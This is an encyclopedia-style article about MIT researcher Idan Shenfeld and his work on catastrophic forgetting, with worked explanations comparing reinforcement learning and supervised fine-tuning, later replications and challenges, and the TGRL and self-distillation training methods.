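# Idan Shenfeld's research on forgetting, personalization and red teaming in language models

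## Idan Shenfeld's career and the training methods he studies

Idan Shenfeld is a machine learning researcher and PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on reinforcement learning (RL), mainly for large language models but also for robots. In RL, a model produces its own answers or actions, and training adjusts it according to the reward they earn. His best-known result, from 2025, is that further training with RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates a fixed set of example answers. In later work, he tries to keep that advantage where no reward is available.

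### Career

According to his 2023 curriculum vitae, Shenfeld finished a computer engineering degree in 2021 at the Technion in Israel, where he did research on reinforcement learning under Aviv Tamar. He then spent a year working on obstacle detection and other problems for General Motors' autonomous vehicle project, and began his doctorate at MIT in September 2022. His adviser there is Pulkit Agrawal, whose Improbable AI Lab works largely on robot learning. In the summer of 2024, Shenfeld was a student researcher at Google DeepMind on the team for post-training, the training a language model gets after its initial, general training on text. That year he and his labmate Zhang-Wei Hong won a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship.

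Shenfeld explained why he left industry in *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training*, a ninety-minute video interview that he and Jonas Hübotter, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, gave to Deep Learning with Yacine in spring 2026. He said that product work values understanding only as a means to better performance, so cleaning the data set often helps more than a new idea. He sees a researcher's contribution as new understanding and does not care about ranking first on a benchmark.

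Shenfeld still appears to be a student. He introduced himself as one in the interview, and Agrawal's web page (*Pulkit Agrawal*) lists him among the lab's current graduate students. As of December 2026, there is no public report that he has graduated or taken a new position.

### The papers and his part in them

Shenfeld wrote his first paper at the Technion with Ron Dorfman and Tamar. It is about agents that learn from recorded data how to adapt to new tasks, and it appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICML two years later, introduced an algorithm that balances a teacher's guidance against the reward for the task itself. The authors credit Shenfeld with identifying the problem, developing the algorithm, deriving the theory with Tamar's help, running the experiments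 and writing the paper.

Shenfeld had a smaller part in the red-teaming paper. Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model respond badly, so that developers can fix the faults. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) automated this search with a second language model that earns extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Hong led the project and the writing, implemented the method and ran the experiments. Shenfeld, the second author, helped with the writing and implemented the LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

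Also in 2024, he and Seungwook Han gave an ICLR workshop talk on *Value Augmented Sampling*, a method for steering a language model while it generates an answer. Two papers with Lars Ankile on teaching robots to assemble parts appeared at IROS 2024 and ICRA 2025. *Learning How Hard to Think* (ICLR 2025), with Mehul Damani as first author, is about using more computation on inputs that need it. Shenfeld and Felix Faltings share first authorship of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (COLM 2025). Their method, PReF, fits a model to an individual user by assuming that people's preferences differ along only a few dimensions, and it was selected for a talk at an ICML workshop. He also contributed to a many-author article on open human feedback in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and to a medical paper on preventing kidney injury after heart surgery.

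The forgetting result comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), to which Shenfeld and Jyothish Pari contributed equally. The paper won the Outstanding Paper Award at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on continual learning and later appeared at ICLR 2026. Around the same time, Shenfeld co-authored two theoretical papers led by Gholamali Aminian, at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026, on how far a model moves from its starting point when training or selection favors high-reward answers. He also co-authored Damani's *Beyond Binary Rewards* (ICLR 2026), on training models to reason about their own uncertainty. MIT EECS presented this work in April 2026 on its news page *Idan Shenfeld*, under the headline "Teaching AI models to say 'I'm not sure'".

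*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) grew out of the forgetting result. Its method trains a model to match the outputs it produces when its prompt includes extra information, such as an expert's worked answer. ICML accepted the paper, and it won the Best Paper Award at an ICLR 2026 workshop on lifelong agents. Shenfeld told Deep Learning with Yacine that after *RL's Razor* he did not want to conclude that people should use RL and throw away every other source of learning. He said that he and Hübotter showed each other their unfinished projects at NeurIPS in December 2025 and found that they had arrived at the same formulation, Hübotter from written feedback such as error messages and Shenfeld from expert demonstrations, so they decided to collaborate. Shenfeld also co-authored two companion papers in 2026, *Reinforcement Learning via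 Self-Distillation* (ICML), led by Hübotter, and *Aligning Language Models From User Interactions*, a preprint led by Thomas Kleine Buening. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (ICML), led by Isha Puri, uses RL to train language models to reason about a whole distribution of answers.

### His stated aims

Most of this work is aimed at models that can keep learning after deployment. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues describe today's models as largely static once deployed, and they imagine agents that assist people over long periods and adapt to new needs. In the interview, he said the large chat services handle around three billion messages a day and called it a waste of data not to learn from them. A developer with a finished data set can shuffle it and choose when to use each part, but a model that learns from daily use has to take in a little every day without losing what it learned before.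 Shenfeld sees the same need in one person's assistant, which has to learn a new preference today and another tomorrow.

When asked what he was working on next, Shenfeld named two open problems, scale and sample efficiency. He said scale is hard to reach in academia, and he hopes the frontier laboratories will take it on. Sample efficiency is how much a model can learn from very little feedback. A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's behavior at once, but the change is lost in the next session. Training makes the change last, but it takes many examples and small steps. He gave a deliberately silly example of the goal, in which a user tells a model never to use the letter F and the model learns this lastingly from one update to its weights.

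Shenfeld's public record contains nothing comparable on AI risk and governance. It consists of technical work, and the interview covers only training methods. The closest he comes to a statement is the ethics paragraph of the red-teaming paper, which he wrote with seven co-authors. In it, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their techniques to cause harm, and say their own goal is to make systems safer by finding weaknesses first. This joint statement concerns one method and is no basis for attributing wider views to Shenfeld.

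### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers in RL treat a model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. A language model's input is a prompt and its output is an answer, while a robot's input is a situation and its output is an action. The expression π(y | x) is the probability that policy π gives to answer y when the prompt is x. The base model, written π₀, is the policy before the fine-tuning under study.

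Both SFT and RL adjust the policy's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is smaller the better the policy meets the aim of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues set the two losses against each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\text{ in }\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\text{ from }\pi_\beta}\big[-\ln \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\text{ in }\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\text{ from }\pi}\big[-\ln \pi(y\mid x)\cdot A(x,y)\big]$$

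The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average and 𝒟 for the collection of prompts. In the SFT loss, the answers come from π_β, a fixed outside source such as human experts, and the loss falls as the policy gives those answers more probability. In the RL loss, the answers come from π itself. Each answer is weighted by its advantage A(x, y), which is its reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. SFT has no equivalent of a negative advantage, because it treats every example in its data set as one to imitate.

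A simple example shows how the two differ. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. With "yes" as the SFT example, the loss starts at −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and falls to about 0.11 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1, so SFT never fully stops pushing the model toward the example.

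Under RL the policy draws several answers, say two of "yes" with reward 1 and two of "no" with reward 0. GRPO, the RL algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues use, in its standard form subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each "yes" then has an advantage of +1 and each "no" an advantage of −1. Once "yes" has a probability of 0.9, about two thirds of such groups of four contain only "yes". Their rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy. The same thing happens when a problem is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong. This is a weakness, because the group then provides no information about what the model should do instead. RL of this kind is also imprecise, because it applies one advantage to a whole answer, which may be hundreds of words long.

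### On-policy and off-policy data

Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model produces at that point in training, as in the RL loss above. Off-policy data comes from people, another model, or an older version of the same model. Researchers usually call training offline when the data set is complete before training begins, as it is in ordinary SFT.

On-policy training is not the same as RL, though. Imitation can also be on-policy, as when a developer has a model answer a set of questions, trains it to imitate its correct answers, and repeats the process with the updated model. Some RL algorithms are off-policy, meaning they learn from stored data that an earlier policy produced.

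Shenfeld explained to Deep Learning with Yacine why the source of the data matters, using the example of a car that learns from recordings of expert drivers. The experts keep to the middle of the road, so the recordings don't show what to do near the wall. The trained car will eventually make a small error that takes it there, and it will have no example to follow. A language model writes one word after another and can drift in the same way, into half-finished answers that no expert would have written. On-policy training lets the model make its own errors during training, when feedback can still correct them. Shenfeld credited this argument, an old one in robotics, to the work on DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm from around 2010.

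On-policy training has two drawbacks: the model must keep generating new answers, which takes computation, and something has to judge them. Shenfeld and colleagues begin their self-distillation paper with the second drawback, noting that on-policy RL can reduce forgetting but needs an explicit reward function, which is often unavailable.

### Catastrophic forgetting and KL divergence

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Larger models and more training data reduce it but have not eliminated it. Researchers measure it as the drop in a model's scores on tests unrelated to the new task after fine-tuning. A fair comparison of two training methods must measure forgetting at the same level of success on the new task,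 because a model that has learned nothing will usually show no forgetting.

The explanation that Shenfeld and his co-authors give for forgetting rests on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the possible answers it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

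In the yes-or-no case, the base model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With the base model first, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. With the fine-tuned model first, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The gap widens as training continues. If the fine-tuned model reaches 0.99 and 0.01, the divergences are 1.61 and 0.64 nats. The first grows without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero, while the second never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

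Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the base model first, the forward KL, and KL(π ‖ π₀) the reverse KL. The forward KL is more sensitive to cases where the fine-tuned model almost never gives answers that the base model used to give.

KL divergence compares two models' outputs rather than their weights, so two models with quite different weights can have a divergence of zero. It also depends on the prompt. A fine-tuned model may answer chemistry questions very differently from its base model and still write the same poems, so any single figure is an average over a chosen set of prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal average over prompts from the new task, which whoever is doing the fine-tuning already has. Prompts from the old tasks would be the more obvious choice for studying forgetting, but a general-purpose model has no clearly bounded list of old tasks.

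## Forgetting after fine-tuning: controlled experiments and a proof

*RL's Razor* compares RL and SFT at equal success on a new task and finds that RL forgets less. Its proposed explanation is that RL leaves the model closer to the base model in KL divergence on the new task's prompts. Several groups have since found the same gap, but one group closed most of it by changing the SFT settings. Tests of the explanation have given mixed results.

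### The comparison at equal success

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model, separately on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. RL and SFT used the same prompts, and RL gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers often add a penalty to RL that grows with the model's KL divergence from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out, so it could not explain why the RL models stayed close to the base model.

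They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (writing code). For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

The result of any one run depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Shenfeld and his coauthors therefore trained dozens of models per method and compared the Pareto frontiers, meaning the runs that no other run of the same method beat on both the new task and the old ones. As new-task accuracy rose, old abilities stayed nearly constant along the RL frontier but fell along the SFT frontier, most sharply in math, where even small gains came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old abilities at moderate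 new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as that accuracy neared its maximum. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry with 7B and 14B models, but the researchers did not run RL at those sizes.

For the math SFT data, Shenfeld and his coauthors drew up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek R1. They found a correct answer for 96% of the problems and kept one for each. The chemistry answers came from GPT-4o. The SFT models therefore had to imitate another model's wording and reasoning as well as its final answers. This is common practice, but it leaves open how SFT would do with answers closer to the model's own.

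### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task, ParityMNIST, on which they could run RL to completion hundreds of times. A small neural network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies are perfect, as in most language tasks. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

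One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. SFT again forgot more than RL, and the two SFT versions had different trade-offs. But when the authors plotted forgetting against the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), the runs from all the methods fell on one curve. They call this relationship an empirical forgetting law. Its R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, was far higher than for changes in the weights:

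| Change from the base model | R² in ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and his coauthors attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They give R² values for the other measures only in the toy task, where forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well.

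They also examined an earlier proposal that RL forgets less because it changes few weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from a low-precision number format, bfloat16, which rounds very small updates away. Using a more precise format removed the sparsity without changing the models' performance.

### Two tests of cause

A correlation between KL and forgetting could arise because large updates increase both, so Shenfeld and colleagues intervened on the training labels in ParityMNIST. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the base model and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than RL, even though it was ordinary offline training. In a second test, they trained a network with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and it matched its teacher on both tasks within noise. In this toy setting, the choice of labels explains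 the gap between SFT and RL, rather than SFT itself.

The evidence from language models is less consistent. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL, much as in the toy task. But SFT on the base model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting. A 1B Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on a 70B model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

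This result is hard to reconcile with the oracle argument, because a model's own correct answers come from the closest fully correct distribution, as the proof below shows. Yet training on a few fixed samples per question moved the model to an estimated KL of 39.3 from its base, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Starting with data close to the base model is evidently not enough to keep the trained model close to it. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers before each pass through the data, SFT reached comparable or better accuracy with little or no forgetting.

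### On-policy data or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in using the model's own answers and in pushing down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's current answers that are correct, while SimPO compares stored correct answers with stored wrong ones. In both forgetting and KL, 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. This suggests that on-policy data is the important feature, though the experiment covered only one task and one model. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different comparisons. They found that REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, learned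 less than GRPO but usually forgot about as little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

Shenfeld and colleagues present their comparison as evidence against the view that RL's advantage comes from negative examples, which they attribute to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The June 2026 version of that paper gives a different explanation, a "selective update mechanism". GRPO makes no update when all sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, so it doesn't train the model on questions it has mastered or cannot yet solve, while SFT pushes the model toward the reference answer every time. Lai and colleagues call this explanation empirically motivated and not formally proven.

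In their own experiment, Lai and colleagues trained a 7B model that handles images and text on seven tasks in sequence. At the end, accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty or the step-by-step reasoning hardly changed GRPO's final accuracy, although training without the penalty was unstable. But the two methods were not equally accurate on every task when compared. On questions about pathology images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. The experiment also used only one learning rate per method, and SFT's was ten times higher than GRPO's.

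The four-way comparison tests only part of their explanation. 1–0 Reinforce updates the model on questions it always answers correctly, though these updates cancel out on average, and the model still forgets little. But like GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce makes no update when every answer is wrong, so skipping questions that are too hard could still be part of what protects a model from forgetting.

### The proof

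The theorem in *RL's Razor* explains why on-policy training might stay close to the base model. It covers a single prompt with a finite set of possible answers, each either correct or wrong. Let p be the model's current distribution, S the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. If one draws answers from p and throws away the wrong ones, the rest follow the distribution q(y) = p(y)/p(S). For any distribution r that gives only correct answers,

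$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)-\ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r ‖ q) is zero only when r equals q. So keeping only the correct samples gives the closest fully correct distribution.

Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. Removing the wrong answers and renormalizing gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL from the base model of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69 nats. If SFT teaches only the rarer answer, the KL is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. If it teaches only the more common one, the KL is 0.92 nats. All three policies always answer correctly, but their distances from the base model differ widely.

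The second half of the proof covers training with a reward of 0 or 1. Each RL update pushes the policy toward q, just as SFT on samples from q would, and the model then draws new answers for the next update. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among the always-correct policies that the model can represent.

One condition is that the possible policies form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient geometry, which the authors acknowledge neural networks generally do not. The theorem also requires each round to fit the policy to q exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary small gradient steps can violate this even in the example above. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, each update raises the scores of correct answers in proportion to their current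 probabilities, so the more common answer gains faster and its share grows past 0.8. The resulting policy's KL is still between 0.69 and 0.92, well below 2.30, but it is no longer the minimum in the theorem.

The theorem also concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the example, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer. If the reweighted policy instead keeps 1% of its probability on wrong answers, the divergence is 1.61 nats. For SFT on the rarer answer, with 1% split evenly between the other correct answer and the wrong ones, it is 3.83 nats. The reweighted policy is closer to π₀ in both directions here, but the two directions can rank policies differently in other cases. The theorem covers only the model's answers to the new task, so it doesn't show anything about forgetting.

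### SFT with gentler settings

The strongest challenge to the comparison came in November 2026. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of the Llama experiments from *Retaining by Doing* and changed only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples per update. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

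| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting in these SFT runs came from their settings. GRPO still preserved more in the 1B model, and in the 8B model it learned more than gentle SFT on IFEval. Chen and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy. Their paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model, but the original settings in the table follow their released training script, which uses a rate ten times higher.

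This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, because its SFT runs already included a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, the gentler settings in the first row. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat its 3B experiments. But with Qwen 2.5 7B, they found SFT settings that gained 34.6 points on the same chemistry task and lost only 1.4 across nine kinds of test. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported substantial losses at high accuracy for that model size. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in Shenfeld's later self-distillation paper, and do not know why.

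These results weaken the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data. They do little to challenge the forgetting law, because gentler SFT may produce a smaller KL. Joshi and colleagues did not report KL, but they did track the size of the weight changes and found no noticeable difference between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. This is consistent with the ParityMNIST results, where weight measures also predicted forgetting poorly.

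Tests on somewhat larger models also favor RL, with exceptions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, using SFT answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. SFT was more prone to forgetting, and the forgetting was much broader in Gemma, whose own answers are presumably less like a Qwen model's. But the Qwen model trained with SFT beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions outside the training task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following in models that other developers had trained further with RL.

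### Later tests of the forgetting law

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, or a linear R² of only 0.27. Pooling the tasks may hide a stronger relationship within each one, because KL was often more than ten times higher on the arithmetic puzzles than on the other tasks. GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of SFT, a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. *GFT* (2026) also reports that, in a 1.5B math model, SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO produced little of either.

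*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, contradicts the law more directly. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one data set, as the law predicts, but often with less forgetting on a biomedical one. Each correlation rests on only six points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

Other apparent counterexamples test something slightly different. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger KL. But they measured KL on the old tasks, and their RL model started from the SFT model instead of the base model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that improves a model through random changes to its weights.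 KL tracked forgetting for that method but not for GRPO. The GRPO runs used a KL penalty and their scores stayed stable, so there was little forgetting to predict. In a small test, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found very different amounts of forgetting for almost equal shifts in outputs, but it measured those shifts with maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL.

### Why a shift in outputs might cause forgetting

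Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities. They do show that the damage affects more than the format of the answers. They compared how models internally represent unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change from the base model. The RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. In ParityMNIST, individual training steps that produced a larger KL change also tended to move the model more directly toward worse performance on clothing pictures.

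One possible cause of forgetting is conflict between the training data and the model's confident predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to words in the SFT answers that differ from what the model confidently predicts. These words produce very large updates, and leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. Answers sampled from the model itself contain few of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that forgetting can occur even when every SFT label is correct, because the model also learns the style of the labels. The proof covers only a simple classifier that gives one-word answers.

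Chen and colleagues represent a model's outputs more abstractly, as a distribution with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. In their simulation, SFT takes probability from the old peak to cover the new target, while RL mostly moves the new peak. With a single peak, however, SFT forgot slightly less than RL, and with two peaks RL also began to forget when the target was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar two-peak model that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero. Neither model includes prompts, so neither captures a language model's ability, in principle, to change its chemistry answers without changing its other answers.

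It is also unclear how much of the loss is permanent. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes its own answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options, so some of the knowledge may still be there but harder to elicit. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test models as large as those of the leading laboratories, or RL algorithms that collect new answers during training but learn partly from older ones.

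## Learning from a teacher: benchmark tests of two algorithms

Two of Shenfeld's algorithms use a teacher to judge a model's outputs during training. In both, the teacher has information that the student lacks, so the student can't always copy the teacher. TGRL uses rewards to decide how far the student should follow the teacher. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) needs no reward. It uses the same model as teacher and student, which keeps the guidance close to what the student can already do. In the paper that introduced SDFT, models trained with it learned more and forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later studies found that careful tuning brings SFT's results close to SDFT's, and that methods similar to SDFT can make models worse at mathematics.

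### TGRL and the Tiger Door maze

In the TGRL paper, Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze called Tiger Door. One cell is a goal and another is a trap, and the two swap places at random between rounds. The teacher can see where they are and walks straight to the goal, but the student can't see them until it touches a button. Because the teacher never needs the button, the student can't learn to touch it by imitation. A student that only imitates learns the average of the teacher's actions across situations it can't tell apart, so at the last fork it turns left or right with equal probability and reaches the goal half the time.

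TGRL therefore trains two policies. The auxiliary policy learns from the task reward alone. The main policy learns from the reward and the teacher, with a weight of α/(1+λ) on imitation. The maximum weight α is fixed, while λ, which is never negative, changes during training:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda_{\text{old}}-\mu\,\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R)\big]$$

Here J_R is the average total reward, π is the main policy, π_R is the auxiliary policy and μ is a step size. Suppose α and λ are both 1 and μ is 0.5, so the teacher's weight is 0.5. If the main policy earns 0.4 more than the auxiliary one, λ falls to 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.56. If it earns 0.4 less, λ rises to 1.2 and the weight falls to 0.45.

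The hardest test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target position by touch alone. The teacher, which was also given the pen's exact position and speed, succeeded 78% of the time. RL without a teacher reached 47%, pure imitation 54% and TGRL 73%. TGRL can outperform a weak teacher. In Tiger Door it reached 100% with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time, though in a harder maze a student with such a teacher reached 65%.

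TGRL used the same settings on all four main benchmark tasks. A rival method, COSIL, matched it on three of them, but only after a search over eight settings for each task. TGRL's weak point is the auxiliary policy, because if that policy learns almost nothing from the reward, even a poor main policy will look good by comparison.

### How self-distillation works

SDFT learns from expert demonstrations. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The student is the model with only the question in its prompt. The teacher is the same model with the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this instruction was enough to stop the teacher from repeating the demonstration word for word.

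At each training step, the student writes an answer. The teacher writes nothing. At every point in the student's answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With π_θ as the student and c as the demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

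The student thus gets guidance in situations it reaches by itself, as in DAgger. SDFT needs only one answer per prompt, while GRPO needs a group. SDFT also gives a separate signal for every token.

The choice of teacher weights also matters. When Shenfeld and colleagues froze the teacher at the base model, training was stable but the teacher didn't improve along with the student. When they used the student's latest weights, small random changes fed back into the teacher and training became unstable. They settled on a moving average of the student's recent weights.

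### The implicit reward

Shenfeld and colleagues also interpret SDFT as RL with a reward that nobody has to write. They start from RL with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy, π_k. The best next policy then has a known form:

$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Anyone who knew this policy could work backward to the reward. Shenfeld and his coauthors don't know it, so they assume that the model with a demonstration in its prompt is a good approximation. Apart from constants that don't affect the result, the reward is then

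$$r(x,y,c)=\ln \pi(y\mid x,c)-\ln \pi_k(y\mid x)$$

This reward is a sum over the tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the student adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the sum. One with 0.05 under the teacher and 0.5 under the student subtracts 2.30. Maximizing this reward gives the same update, on average, as minimizing the KL divergence above. However, the researchers got the best results with the teacher first in the KL divergence, so the derivation doesn't exactly describe the training behind their results.

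The assumption requires the teacher to do nearly as well on the task as the best policy would and to stay about as close to the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on ToolAlpaca, where a model has to choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

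These figures make the assumption plausible for this task. But a perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration contained the right call. And although the teacher is closer to the base model than SFT is, another successful policy might be closer still.

### Learning skills without losing others

The main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT and two attempts to improve SFT. DFT reweights the examples to imitate on-policy training. Re-invocation follows SFT with a second stage, in which the model learns from the original base model on general prompts. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on the six older benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*:

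| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT with re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT had the best result in every column but didn't eliminate forgetting. After chemistry training, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, though SFT's fell to 35.3. When the researchers trained one model on the three skills in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones. With SFT, each skill declined soon after training moved on to the next.

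SDFT's advantage over SFT depends on the model's size, because a small model makes poor use of a demonstration. On the chemistry task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but about four points better at 7B and seven points better at 14B.

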